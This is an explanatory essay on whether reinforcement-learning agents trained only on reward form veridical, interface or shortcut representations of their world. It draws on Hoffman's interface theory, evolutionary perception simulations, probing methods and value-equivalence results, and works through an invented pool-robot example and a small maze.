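# Veridical and Shortcut Representations in Reinforcement-Learning Agents Trained on Reward

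## What it means for a reward-trained agent to represent its world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. Training shifts the agent toward behaviour that collects more reward. These agents play chess and Go above human level, control robots and choose which advertisements to show.

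Reward depends on what an agent does, not on whether its representation of the world is accurate. In the second edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto distinguish reinforcement learning from the search for patterns in unlabelled data because the learner's problem is to maximise reward, although finding structure in its experience may help. An agent could therefore represent its surroundings very inaccurately and lose no reward, as long as the errors never led it to a worse action.

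Donald Hoffman and colleagues proposed the interface theory of perception for animals under natural selection. Applied to a reward-trained agent, it predicts that the agent's internal states will generally be inaccurate, because they will encode what is useful for getting reward rather than the actual state of the world. It is about as easy to argue the opposite. An agent that acts well in many different situations has to tell them apart somehow, and tracking the real differences may be the most efficient way to do it.

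### A robot among pools

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog whose eggs survive only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty, an example adapted from Hoffman's group. We can replace the frog with an invented robot that walks along an endless row of pools. Each new pool is equally likely to have any salinity between 0 and 40 grams of salt per litre. At every pool the robot either settles, which ends the run, or walks on to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for settling in a pool with 15 to 25 grams per litre, and 0 for settling elsewhere or walking on.

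The basic vocabulary of the field fits this robot easily. The *state* is how the environment stands at a given moment: the pool at hand, with its salinity, colour and depth. The *observation* is whatever part of that reaches the robot, say a salinity meter's reading and a camera image. Settling and walking are the *actions*, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to situations. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

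G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts for 0.81 now. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run could go on forever, and it favours reaching the goal soon.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. An *action value*, usually written Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Under the best policy, the robot settles in good pools and walks on from bad ones. The next pool is good one time in four, and settling there gives a return of 1; otherwise the robot walks on again. If W is the value of walking on, then W = 0.9 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × W), which comes to about 0.69. Walking on is worth this much from any pool, while settling is worth 1 in a good pool and 0 in a bad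 one.

That calculation used knowledge of how the pools are distributed. A *model-based* agent plans with such knowledge, which either its designers supplied or one of its components learned. A *model-free* agent learns a policy or a value function without any component built or trained to simulate the environment. A model-free robot would arrive at 0.69 by trial and error over many runs. The question about accuracy is most pressing for model-free agents because nobody gave them a model of the world.

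How much the agent can observe also matters. Under *full observation* the input reveals the whole state, as a chessboard nearly does for a chess player. Under *partial observation* some of the state is hidden. Suppose the robot's meter is noisy, and the robot may spend a step on a second reading. One reading of 24 grams then leaves real doubt about whether the pool is good, and the robot does better if it combines both readings. The ideal summary of everything observed so far is a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, an agent with an exact belief state needs nothing else from its past to act optimally, but computing one is usually intractable. Practical agents often use a recurrent network instead, whose internal activations carry a running summary forward. Accuracy about hidden facts clearly helps such agents earn reward,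 whereas under full observation the facts are already in the input and the agent has less reason to reconstruct them.

Sutton and Barto mostly leave aside how an agent gets its state signal and ask what it should do with it. The first question is harder to set aside in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks compute the policy or the values. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines a state representation as the output of an encoder, a function that turns a sequence of observations into a list of numbers from which the rest of the network computes actions or values. Training on reward shapes both the encoder and the rest of the network.

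### Veridical encodings, interfaces and shortcuts

Suppose that in the region where the robot trains, an alga turns the water green whenever the salinity is 15 to 25 grams and leaves every other pool clear. Three robots trained there could learn quite different encodings. A *veridical* encoding records the salinity. An *interface* encoding records only whether the pool is good or bad, grouping states by payoff. A *shortcut* encoding records a cue that matches the relevant variable during training but may not elsewhere, in this case the water's colour.

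| Pool | Veridical | Interface | Shortcut | Best action | Action under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training region: 5 g, clear | 5 | bad | clear | walk | walk |
| Training region: 20 g, green | 20 | good | green | settle | settle |
| Training region: 35 g, clear | 35 | bad | clear | walk | walk |
| New region: 5 g, green | 5 | bad | green | walk | settle |
| New region: 20 g, clear | 20 | good | clear | settle | walk |

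In the training region, all three robots act identically and earn the same return, so no amount of further training there would select one over another on the basis of reward.

The interface robot also loses no reward by giving pools of 5 and 35 grams the same code. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition under which an encoder keeps what it needs to predict the return, which is that any two situations with the same code have the same optimal value for every action. The two pools meet this condition because in both of them settling is worth 0 and walking is worth 0.69. The robot can therefore merge them, but it doesn't have to, since the veridical encoding also satisfies the condition. Any pressure toward the interface encoding must come from something else, such as limited capacity. Echchahed and Castro note that a representation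 with too much information can slow learning, while one with too little keeps the agent from reaching the optimal policy.

The shortcut robot's success in a new region depends on which pools are green there. If a different alga colours a quarter of the pools at random, the robot still settles in the first green pool it meets, and three times out of four that pool is bad. The value of walking on falls from 0.69 to about 0.17. If the new alga grows only in fresh water, the value falls to zero. For the interface robot, which judges pools by the meter, the value stays at 0.69 in both cases. It would do badly if what earns reward changed. Berke and colleagues give their frogs a second need, fly larvae that live in fresh water, and a frog that cannot tell fresh pools from very salty ones then goes hungry in about half its attempts to feed.

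"Interface" describes which distinctions an encoding draws, while "shortcut" describes which cue drives it, so the three kinds of representation do not form a single scale from good to bad. The shortcut robot might encode only "good" and "bad", in which case it has an interface driven by the wrong cue. It might instead encode colour precisely and accurately. Finding that an agent encodes one variable accurately therefore does not rule out reliance on a shortcut for another.

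A faithful encoding also need not be complete. For a quantity with a natural order, Berke and colleagues count an encoding as veridical if it preserves that order, so that each code covers one unbroken stretch of the scale. A robot that distinguished only "low", "middling" and "high" would have a coarse but veridical encoding. The good-or-bad encoding is not veridical, because "bad" covers both ends of the scale but not the middle. Neither robot has to represent the depth of the pool, since omitting depth makes an encoding incomplete but does not make it false.

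By the same criterion, the contrast would disappear if reward simply rose with salinity. "Good" and "bad" would then coincide with "salty" and "fresh", and the interface would be veridical by accident. Veridical and interface representations can be distinguished only in environments where reward does not consistently rise or fall with the property being represented.

### When a network contains a model of the world

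Researchers have to find out what a trained network encodes, whereas they can stipulate what an invented robot encodes, and they often use the term "world model" loosely. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses it for a learned representation of how the environment changes, one that supports prediction, simulation and decisions. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a less demanding definition. They cover only the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, but they offer criteria that an experimenter can check.

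Their set-up has a world W, an observation function α that turns the world into input data, and a network that turns the input into an output. Cut the network at some inner layer. Call the part before the cut f₁, which carries the input to the activations Z, and the part after it f₂, which carries Z to the output. The layer contains a model M of the world if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that for every state w

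g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In words, reading M off the activations gives the same answer as reading it off the world. For the robot, w is the actual pool, α is the meter and camera, φ(w) is the salinity, and g might be a weighted sum of activations that equals 20 whenever the pool holds 20 grams. Both g and φ have to be simple. For g that often means linear, and for φ it may only mean that a person can understand it. Without this restriction every network would qualify, because one could pick any g and define M as its output.

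In practice, the function g is a *probe*, a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not whether the network uses it.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. If the robot's meter outputs salinity as a number, finding salinity one layer further in does not show that training produced it. Trivial cases can be hard to spot. Li and colleagues cite Floris Takens's theorem that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity usually contain a faithful image of an n-dimensional system, so an agent that receives a stack of recent observations may already have the full state in its input.

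A model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. An interface encoding for a single task is not emergent, because "good or bad" can be read from whether the robot settles or walks. A model of salinity would be emergent, because pools of 5 and 35 grams lead to the same output but different internal states.

Finally, a model is *causal* if it accounts for part of the network's later output. The natural way to check this is with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the agent's input or activations. While the robot is in a 20-gram pool, for example, one could alter its activations until the probe reads 35 and see whether it walks away. If it still settles, the network most likely represented the salinity but did not use it.

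Whether an agent represents its world depends on what is inside the network, and good performance does not settle that question. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. They expect real networks to satisfy the equations only approximately, and they take an approximate fit as evidence that a model explains part of the behaviour, while cruder rules may explain the rest.

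Their definition doesn't require information about the consequences of actions, which matters for agents. A robot could encode the salinity of every pool exactly and hold no information about what happens when it walks on. It is therefore clearer to reserve "world model" for the stronger notion of information inside an agent from which one can compute the consequences of actions, and to call what Li and colleagues define a representation of state.

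### Degrees of reward-only training

Reward-only training uses only reward or game outcome as its learning signal, with no labels for the state of the world and no objective of predicting observations. Researchers use this phrase, or similar ones, for methods that differ considerably in how much information reaches the agent. We need to establish how much information reached the agents in a study before its findings about their representations can count for or against the interface prediction.

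The sparsest training signal is the return alone. Evolutionary methods, as Sutton and Barto describe them, run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them and repeat. They never estimate a value or use information about which states a policy passed through. The pool robot's training would receive only the total reward for each candidate policy. Basic policy-gradient methods use the same signal more finely, adjusting a network toward the actions that preceded high returns.

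Most modern agents also learn values, and they commonly train each estimate on a later one. The rule, temporal-difference learning, is

V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where s′ is the state that came next and η sets the size of the step. Say the robot currently values a clear pool at 0.5, walks on without reward, and arrives at a green pool that it values at 1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and with η at 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.54. Every number here still traces back to reward. But the network now gets a correction at each step, and the correction concerns what lies ahead, so information about where a state leads becomes useful to it in a way that a bare total does not make it.

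AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had considerably more to learn from. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained its network on the results of games against itself and on move probabilities from a tree search. The search plays candidate lines forward under the exact rules, so the system had a perfect simulator throughout. The training used no human games and no labels for chess concepts, so it was reward-only in the sense above. AlphaZero is still not model-free, because the search supplied consequences that the network never had to work out unaided.

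Agents with auxiliary losses are at the far end of the scale. Their networks make extra predictions alongside the main task, and these, as Echchahed and Castro put it, shape the networks' representations indirectly. An agent still belongs on the scale if it predicts the next reward, but not if it predicts the next observation. Strictly, predicting the network's own next internal code also excludes an agent, since that target does not come from reward either.

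Ni and colleagues show that an encoding sufficient for predicting rewards and observations is also sufficient for determining optimal action values, but the reverse need not hold. If the pool robot had to predict its meter's next reading in the same pool, it would have to represent the 5-gram and 35-gram pools differently, whereas reward alone lets it represent them the same way. If a probe then found salinity in the robot's activations, that would be evidence about the effect of training on prediction, and would not show whether reward alone can produce the same representation.

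## Evolutionary models of perception and what they predict

Hoffman's interface theory starts from the premise that natural selection favours a perceptual system only through its effect on fitness, the offspring an animal leaves, so accuracy that doesn't affect fitness brings no advantage. Hoffman's group concludes that selection tunes perception to payoffs, and that even our perceptions of space and solid objects do not resemble the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue icon in the corner of the screen lets the user open or delete a file that is neither blue nor in a corner.

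The support for this view comes from simulations and a theorem. Both score agents by a numerical payoff, which makes them similar to reinforcement learning, but their results depend heavily on how much the agents are penalized for using information and how many tasks they face.

### Truth against a single colour boundary

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) made simulated agents compete in pairs. In the simplest game there are three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food, and each agent takes one. An agent using the strategy "truth" sees the exact amounts and takes the best available territory. An agent using "simple" sees a territory as green if its food exceeds a fixed boundary and red otherwise, and picks at random among the green territories if there are any. Seeing less takes less time, so the agent using simple chooses first. Each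 bit of information an agent uses also reduces its payoff, and strategies with higher net payoffs make up more of the next generation.

An agent that sees only whether each territory's resources fall above or below a single boundary can collect nearly as much as one that knows the exact amounts. With the boundary at 58, close to the best position, the paper's formula gives a simple agent that chooses first about 70 units on average, compared with about 75 for perfect knowledge. The simple agent needs 3 bits to represent the three territories, while exact amounts take about 20. The simple strategy drove the truth strategy to extinction for most boundary positions. Even when the boundary was badly placed, the truth strategy won only if acquiring information reduced an agent's payoff only slightly.

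Mark and colleagues then tested more complicated worlds. Adding a second resource that only the truth strategy could detect let it survive against the strategy with the best-placed boundary, as long as each bit of information cost less than about 0.2 units. Adding territories also helped the truth strategy, but only up to about eight, after which the cost of inspecting them exceeded the gain.

These games are evidence against detailed perception more than against accurate perception. Every green territory holds more food than every red one, so the simple strategy preserves the order of food quantities and counts as coarse but veridical. The disadvantage of detail also depends on how much payoff the game deducts for information. Mark and colleagues gave agents increasing numbers of evenly spaced boundaries and found that, with no deduction, the payoff levelled off at about ten boundaries.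 Further boundaries lowered the payoff only when there was a deduction.

The interface theory depends on a stronger result, that percepts which don't preserve the order of quantities in the world can outcompete percepts which do. Mark and colleagues tested this with a payoff that peaks in the middle of the range, as it does for salinity in the earlier pool example. They compared two kinds of agent with three percepts each. One kind had to preserve the order of the quantities, while the other could assign very low and very high quantities to the same percept. They report that the second kind can drive the first to extinction, even when the truth strategy also competes.

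### Percepts that evolve from random beginnings

Hoffman's group later sorted perceptual strategies by how much of the world's structure they preserve. They treat a strategy as a function from a set of world states W to a set of percepts X. In a *naive realist* strategy, the percepts are an exact copy of part of the world. In a *critical realist* strategy, the percepts need not be a copy, but the function preserves relations such as order. An *interface* strategy is any function from W to X, and a *strict* interface strategy is one that does not preserve those relations. Payoff is not part of the formal definition of an interface strategy. The group tested the further claim that selection will favor interface strategies that classify states by payoff, using genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed successive generations of candidate solutions with random mutations.

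In one of these, Mark bred robots that collect cans on a grid. A square can hold 0 to 10 cans, and picking them up earns 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 or 0 points, so five cans are best. A robot sees only whether a square is red or green. Its genes determine which colour it sees for each number of cans and what it does next. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to assign the colours, and the first generation received random assignments.

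After 500 generations, the skilled robots all saw one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other colour for 2 to 8. This split separates low-scoring squares from high-scoring ones. If every number of cans is equally common, squares of the first colour are worth 0.5 points on average and squares of the second about 6.6. Separating small numbers from large ones, 0 to 5 from 6 to 10, would give averages of 4.8 and 3.8, so a robot would have little reason to prefer either colour.

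Hoffman (2016) summarized such simulations in *The Interface Theory of Perception* by saying that veridical perceptions are never fitter than nonveridical ones "of equal complexity" tuned to fitness. The restriction to equal complexity is important because a robot with only two colours for eleven quantities has to use them to show either the order of the quantities or their payoffs. A robot with eleven colours could see the exact number of cans and still collect as many points as the interface robot, provided the extra colours required no extra resources.

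Hoffman's group also argues that the result is general because payoffs that rise or fall steadily with a quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible payoff functions. This is weak support, since the payoffs found in environments are not an even sample of those functions. The group argues more convincingly from biology that payoffs peaking at intermediate amounts are common, since animals need moderate amounts of water, salt and warmth.

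### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

Simulations cover only the cases that someone runs, so Hoffman's group looked for a proof. Their Fitness Beats Truth theorem starts with a set of world states, each with a prior probability and a payoff. A fixed perceptual map turns states into percepts. Several states can produce the same percept, so the agent has only a *posterior*, the probability of each state given what it perceives.

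Two competing strategies use the same map and the same posterior. The theorem's "truth" agent, which differs from the one in the 2010 games, picks the most likely state and values each option at its payoff in that state. The "fitness" agent values each option at its expected payoff over all the states consistent with the percept. Each agent chooses the option it values most, and agents with higher payoffs have more offspring.

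Suppose a percept leaves three states open, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Acting on it pays 0 in the first state and 10 in each of the others, and the agent can instead take a sure payoff of 5. The truth agent settles on the first state, expects 0 and takes the 5. The fitness agent calculates

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6

and acts on the percept. It gains 1 more on average each time this choice comes up.

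The fitness agent can never do worse, because no rule for using a given percept can beat the rule that maximises expected payoff. The theorem's main result is that this agent does strictly better for most combinations of priors and payoffs, and that the proportion approaches one as the number of percepts grows.

The truth agent in this contest is a poor representative of accurate perception, because it discards its posterior and acts on a single state, which in the example is wrong 60% of the time. A Bayesian agent that keeps the whole posterior also calculates an expected payoff of 6 and ties with the fitness agent. If the payoffs later change to 10, 0 and 0, the same posterior gives an expected payoff of 4, so the Bayesian agent switches to the sure 5. An agent that had stored only the number 6 would keep passing up the sure 5 and would average 4.

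Hoffman's group makes a broader claim that would apply to this objection. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, they say that space, time, objects and shapes are the wrong terms for describing reality. On that view, a posterior over shapes or salinities is already part of the interface, however carefully an agent calculates with it. The claim doesn't remove the tie in the theorem, because the theorem gives both agents a posterior over the true states. It is also weaker for artificial agents in simulated worlds, where the programmers wrote the state of the world and can compare it with what the agent encodes.

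For reinforcement learning, the outcome of the theorem's comparison is largely settled in advance. An action value is an expected return, so an agent that learns action values is learning to do what the fitness agent does. Which states such an agent tells apart remains an open question, and the theorem cannot be used to resolve it because it holds the perceptual map fixed.

### Which distinctions earn their keep

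Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) use a small example to distinguish how useful an encoding is from how much information it contains. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, they take a world with four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11), list all 15 ways to group the states, and work out how well an agent could do with each grouping.

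If the task is to name the first bit, an encoding that groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 holds 1 bit of information about the world and allows a perfect score. Another encoding groups 00 with 10 and keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly (2 bits), and half the time it leaves two possibilities (1 bit), so it holds 1.5 bits on average. Yet an agent using it can score at most 75%, because it cannot tell 00 from 10, which need different answers.

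Now suppose the agent also has to name the second bit, a task it faces as often as the first. The last two columns of the table give the average score over both tasks, calculated from the paper's model.

| Encoding | Information | First bit | Second bit | Average, answers may depend on the task | Average, one set of answers for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
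| {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 1.5 bits | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| All four separate | 2 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

When the agent knows which task it faces and can answer accordingly, the ranking from the first task reverses and the full encoding performs best. When it must give the same answer to a state in both tasks, all three encodings tie. The correct answers in states 01 and 10 are opposite in the two tasks, and more perceptual detail doesn't help an agent that can't tell which task it faces. Having many goals can therefore favour a more detailed encoding only if the agent knows its current goal.

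The list, which Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues call an atlas, also shows why an encoding with less information can score higher. Splitting a group of states into smaller groups can never lower the best achievable score, because the agent can give the same answer for all of them. Across all 135 cases in which one encoding refines another on a single task, the finer encoding allowed a higher score in 90 and an equal score in 45. The one-bit encoding beats the 1.5-bit encoding on the first task because it draws a different distinction. Removing distinctions from the 1.5-bit encoding would not have raised its score.

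Subtracting a penalty for each bit an encoding uses changes this. In the two-task case with task-dependent answers, the full encoding scores 0.25 more than the one-bit encoding but uses one more bit, so the one-bit encoding has the higher net score if the penalty is more than 0.25 per bit. When the first bit is the only task, any penalty makes the full encoding the worse choice.

### One perceptual system for many goals

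In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh asked whether having many fitness functions would make perception more veridical. They saw no principled reason that it would, but left the question open until someone built detailed models. Berke and colleagues built such a model with Mark's framework. Their agents perceive eleven quantities of a resource as red or green, and the payoff never simply rises or falls with quantity. In each round, an agent sees between two and eleven of the quantities, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff under the current payoff function, and picks something of that colour. The agent always knows which payoff function applies, so it can change its actions to suit the goal even though its percepts are fixed.

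Each simulation ran for 1,500 generations of 1,000 agents, and each agent had 100 rounds to collect payoffs. Agents reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, and each colour in a copied percept map had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions and counted those in which the most common percept map was veridical, meaning that one colour covered the low quantities and the other the high ones.

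With a single payoff function, that happened in 8% of simulations, mostly where payoffs were lopsided and the interface preserved order by accident. It happened in 12% of simulations with five functions, in more than half with 200, and in 97% with 2,000. Only about 1% of possible percept maps are veridical, so neither the random starting population nor the mutations favoured this result.

Two payoff functions are enough to produce a veridical map if they conflict sharply. The first simulations needed hundreds, but many of those randomly drawn functions resembled one another. In a second set, Berke and colleagues used only two functions and varied how much their curves overlapped. With almost complete overlap, 90% of simulations still ended in a strict interface. With about 50% overlap, 91% ended in a veridical map, and with about 10% overlap, all of them did.

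Two assumptions matter for applying this to networks. Nearby quantities have similar payoffs in these simulations, and Berke and colleagues expect no tendency toward order if payoffs vary unpredictably from one quantity to the next. They also expect interfaces to return when an agent has more perceptual dimensions than tasks, since it could then devote a dimension to each task. A frog with two such dimensions could perceive "good for eggs" and "good for food" separately and never perceive salinity itself. Neural networks usually have far more internal dimensions than tasks.

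### The separation condition

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, a preprint that has not had peer review either, turns the idea behind these simulations into a theorem. An encoding assigns one of M codes to each of a finite number of world states. A task is a function f that gives each state a value, and the agent has to estimate that value from the code. Tasks arrive with certain frequencies. The encoding stays the same for all of them, while the agent may use the codes differently for each. The distance between two states w₁ and w₂ is the average, over tasks, of the squared difference in their values:

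σ²(w₁, w₂) = average of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))².

The task set *separates* two states if they differ in value on tasks that come up with positive frequency. Dalla Riva proves in a preprint that an encoding allows error-free estimates exactly when it never gives separated states the same code, and calls such encodings ecologically veridical. States that the task set does not separate can share a code or not without affecting performance.

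In the four-state world, suppose that naming the first bit and naming the second are equally common tasks. States 00 and 01 then differ on half the tasks, so their distance is 0.5, while 00 and 11 differ on all of them, so their distance is 1. Every pair of states has a nonzero distance, so only the full encoding avoids error. The average squared error of any other encoding depends on the distances between the states it merges, and is 0.125 for the one-bit encoding in the table and 0.0625 for the 1.5-bit encoding.

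A single task does not require an agent to distinguish states of equal value, so an interface can merge them without error. This is how Dalla Riva explains the results of Hoffman's group. As with the pool robot, the merging is optional unless codes are scarce or detail is penalized.

Even a single task separates all states if no two have exactly the same value, and Dalla Riva shows that this happens with probability one when the values come from a continuous distribution. In the earlier example, two cans and eight cans were worth the same because Mark made the payoffs symmetrical. An agent that has to estimate values precisely therefore has more reason to keep states apart than one that only has to choose between two actions. Exact ties still occur, and they can even hold between whole models of an environment, which is called value equivalence.

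When there are fewer codes than the tasks require, some states that the tasks distinguish must share a code. The best encoding minimizes the total distance between merged states, weighted by how common the states are, so it preserves the distinctions that matter most often or for the highest stakes. Suppose the agent in the four-state world has only two codes. If the two tasks are equally common, encoding either bit gives an error of 0.125. If three tasks in four concern the first bit, encoding that bit gives an error of 0.0625, while encoding the second gives 0.1875.

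The capacity limit also helps explain why order appeared in Berke's simulations. The agents had only two colours for eleven quantities, so they had to merge most of them. Since nearby quantities have similar payoffs, merging neighbours does the least harm across many tasks, and this produces one block of red and one of green. With eleven colours, any assignment of a different colour to each quantity would have worked equally well, even if the colours came in a random order. Dalla Riva's theorem concerns which states receive different codes, not how the codes relate to one another. Ecological veridicality is therefore weaker than full veridicality, which also requires the relations between codes to match those in the world.

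### Learning within a lifetime

Several critics argue that an animal may need more than an interface to meet even one need if it has to adjust to circumstances. Anderson, whom Dalla Riva quotes, objected in 2015 that Hoffman's group had considered adaptation only over evolutionary time, while animals also regulate themselves from moment to moment. If an animal perceives only that its salt level is wrong, it can't tell whether to seek salt or water.

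The pool robot illustrates this with no change to its reward. We can give it a tool that brings any bad pool into the good range in one step, if it chooses correctly between adding salt and adding fresh water. Fixing a pool and settling in the next step is worth 0.9, while walking on is worth about 0.83. The robot should now add salt at 5 grams and fresh water at 35. The wider range of useful actions therefore requires it to distinguish pools that it could treat alike when it could only settle or walk on.

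Hummel raised the related problem of changing needs in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*. In the example, an animal's percepts are tuned perfectly to Wednesday's needs, but on Thursday the right amount of some resource becomes 75. If the animal's interface gives 75 and 25 the same percept, it cannot learn to prefer 75 to 25. An animal whose percepts follow the quantity can learn a new response without changing how it perceives. Hummel's case is a sequence of two tasks with one fixed encoding, so it falls under the separation condition, but only if selection acts on animals that lived through both days, because selection on Wednesday alone would not prepare them for Thursday.

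Martínez (2019) offered a family of counterexamples to the interface theory. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, these counterexamples depend on information that is useful only in combination with other signals. Suppose the good range of salinity is higher in warm water, and the robot encodes salinity before it reads the temperature. Salinity alone does not determine which pools are good, so the robot has to pass on something closer to the salinity itself. Many neural networks also compute intermediate quantities before combining them, so the objection is especially relevant to their early layers.

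Together these objections weaken the inference from "selection follows payoffs" to "percepts group states by payoff". The inference holds for an agent with one need, few actions and no later use for its percepts. Hoffman's group could still answer that the distinctions an animal keeps are those its payoffs require, and this claim agrees with the separation condition.

### From natural selection to gradient training

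Most deep reinforcement learning adjusts a network by gradient steps, which are small changes to its weights in the direction that improves an estimate of reward or value. This differs from the evolutionary models in ways that affect their predictions.

In the Fitness Beats Truth theorem, the perceptual map is fixed and the agents differ in how they use it. A trained network learns the map and how to use it together, since each gradient step changes both the encoder and the layers that use its output. The genetic algorithms are closer to network training because they let the map change, although only through random mutations.

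Gradient training also has no population of rival strategies. In the 2010 games, the truth strategy did badly partly because the simple strategy moved first and could take the best territory. A detailed encoding inside a network has no comparable disadvantage. If a distinction doesn't affect reward, there is no gradient for or against it, so the network may keep whatever its input and random starting weights happen to preserve. Evolutionary reinforcement-learning methods are an exception and should behave more like the simulations.

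The largest difference between these models and a standard network is probably that the models restrict detail. Mark and colleagues penalised agents for each bit, and later simulations allowed only two colours. A standard network does the same number of calculations for an input whether its activations carry one bit about salinity or six. Narrow layers and penalties on large weights can create pressure to discard information, but the designer chooses how strong that pressure is. A network with plenty of spare capacity lacks the main pressure that favours an interface. It also lacks the pressure that produced order in Berke's simulations, because a network that can keep every state separate has no need to merge neighbouring ones.

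The argument about optimal encodings does apply to reinforcement-learning agents, because it depends on the tasks and not on how a solution is found. If two states require different treatment, an agent that encodes them identically cannot perform optimally, whether it evolved or learned by gradients. Training may still fail to find a good encoding. Dalla Riva (2026) makes the same reservation about a version of the theorem for next-word prediction in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

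The argument also requires the encoding to stay fixed when the goal changes, which is true of only some networks. If a network receives its goal only after the encoder has processed the observation, one encoding must serve every goal. If the goal enters at the first layer, the network can encode the same observation differently for each goal and could in principle use a separate interface for each.

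A strong reading of the interface theory predicts that an agent trained on one reward should discard properties of the world that do not affect its payoffs. Probes should then fail to find these properties in the agent's later layers, even when the input contains them. The separation condition leaves open whether such properties survive, so finding them would count against the strong reading, but failing to find them would be consistent with both views. Any agent that performs near the optimum should retain the properties that distinguish separated states, so finding those does not favor either view.

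Experiments that vary training should be more informative. If an agent receives its goal as input and uses one encoder for all goals, adding conflicting goals should make new properties of the world readable from its activations. A few sharply conflicting goals should reveal more properties than many similar ones. Narrowing the network should first remove distinctions that matter only for rare goals or small rewards. If researchers freeze the encoder and train the rest of the network on a new reward, performance should reach a limit that more training cannot overcome when the encoder has merged states that the new reward separates, as happens to Hummel's animal on Thursday.

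None of these models predicts whether an agent will rely on a shortcut. Dalla Riva's theorem assumes that every state has a positive probability, but a clear pool of 20 grams never occurs in the region where the pool robot trained. In that region, an encoding of the water's colour separates every pair of pools that needs separating, so it meets the condition as well as an encoding of salinity does.

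## What a single reward function leaves undetermined

An agent can know the exact value of every action and still not know where the actions lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one rewarded goal. The optimal value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so squares at the same distance have the same value, and an agent cannot tell from the values which of those squares an action reaches.

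### Equal values in a maze

In a small invented maze, for example, a robot moves up, down, left or right by one square and stays put if it walks into a wall. One step after reaching the exit, it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Falling into the pit ends the run with no reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Middle | wall | wall | exit |
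| Lower arm | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Below | wall | pit | wall |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a square d steps from the exit has an optimal value of 0.9ᵈ. A3 and B3 are worth 0.9, A2 and B2 are worth 0.81, and A1 and B1, both three steps away, are worth 0.729.

A researcher could not fully work out the layout from the robot's exact optimal action values. Moving left from A2 is worth 0.656, or 0.9 × 0.729, so it must lead to a square worth 0.729, which could be A1 or B1. A false map on which that move leads to B1 gives every action in every square the same optimal value as the true map. Moving right from A2 could also lead to B3 instead of A3. The robot loses nothing by relying on such a map if it checks which square it is in before each move. But if it planned its whole route from A2 in advance, it might go right and then up, and walk into a wall.

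The ambiguity in this maze comes from ties, and in a finite environment without chance, almost any reward function that gives a different reward in each state would remove it. Chance makes the problem harder. Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four upward, some environments have dynamics that nobody could recover from the action values for one reward function, even with the values for every policy and every discount factor. In a four-state example, an action in a start state leads to one of three final states, each with its own reward. Whatever the three rewards are, the middle one equals the expected reward of some lottery over the other two states. An action that always leads to the state with the middle reward therefore has the same value as an action that leads to the lottery.

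### Models that differ and give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned ties of this kind into a definition. In their terms, a model gives a reward for each action in each state and a probability for each possible next state. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to every state. The model then yields an updated number for each state s:

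(T_π v)(s) = average of r(s, a) + γv(s′),

where the average runs over the actions a that the policy may choose and the next states s′ that the model predicts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updated numbers in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

The true map of the maze and the false one are value equivalent for the optimal value function, because that function gives A1 and B1 the same value. They stop being equivalent if we add the value function of a policy that goes right along the upper arm and left along the lower one, because under that policy A1 has a value of 0.729 and B1 has a value of 0.

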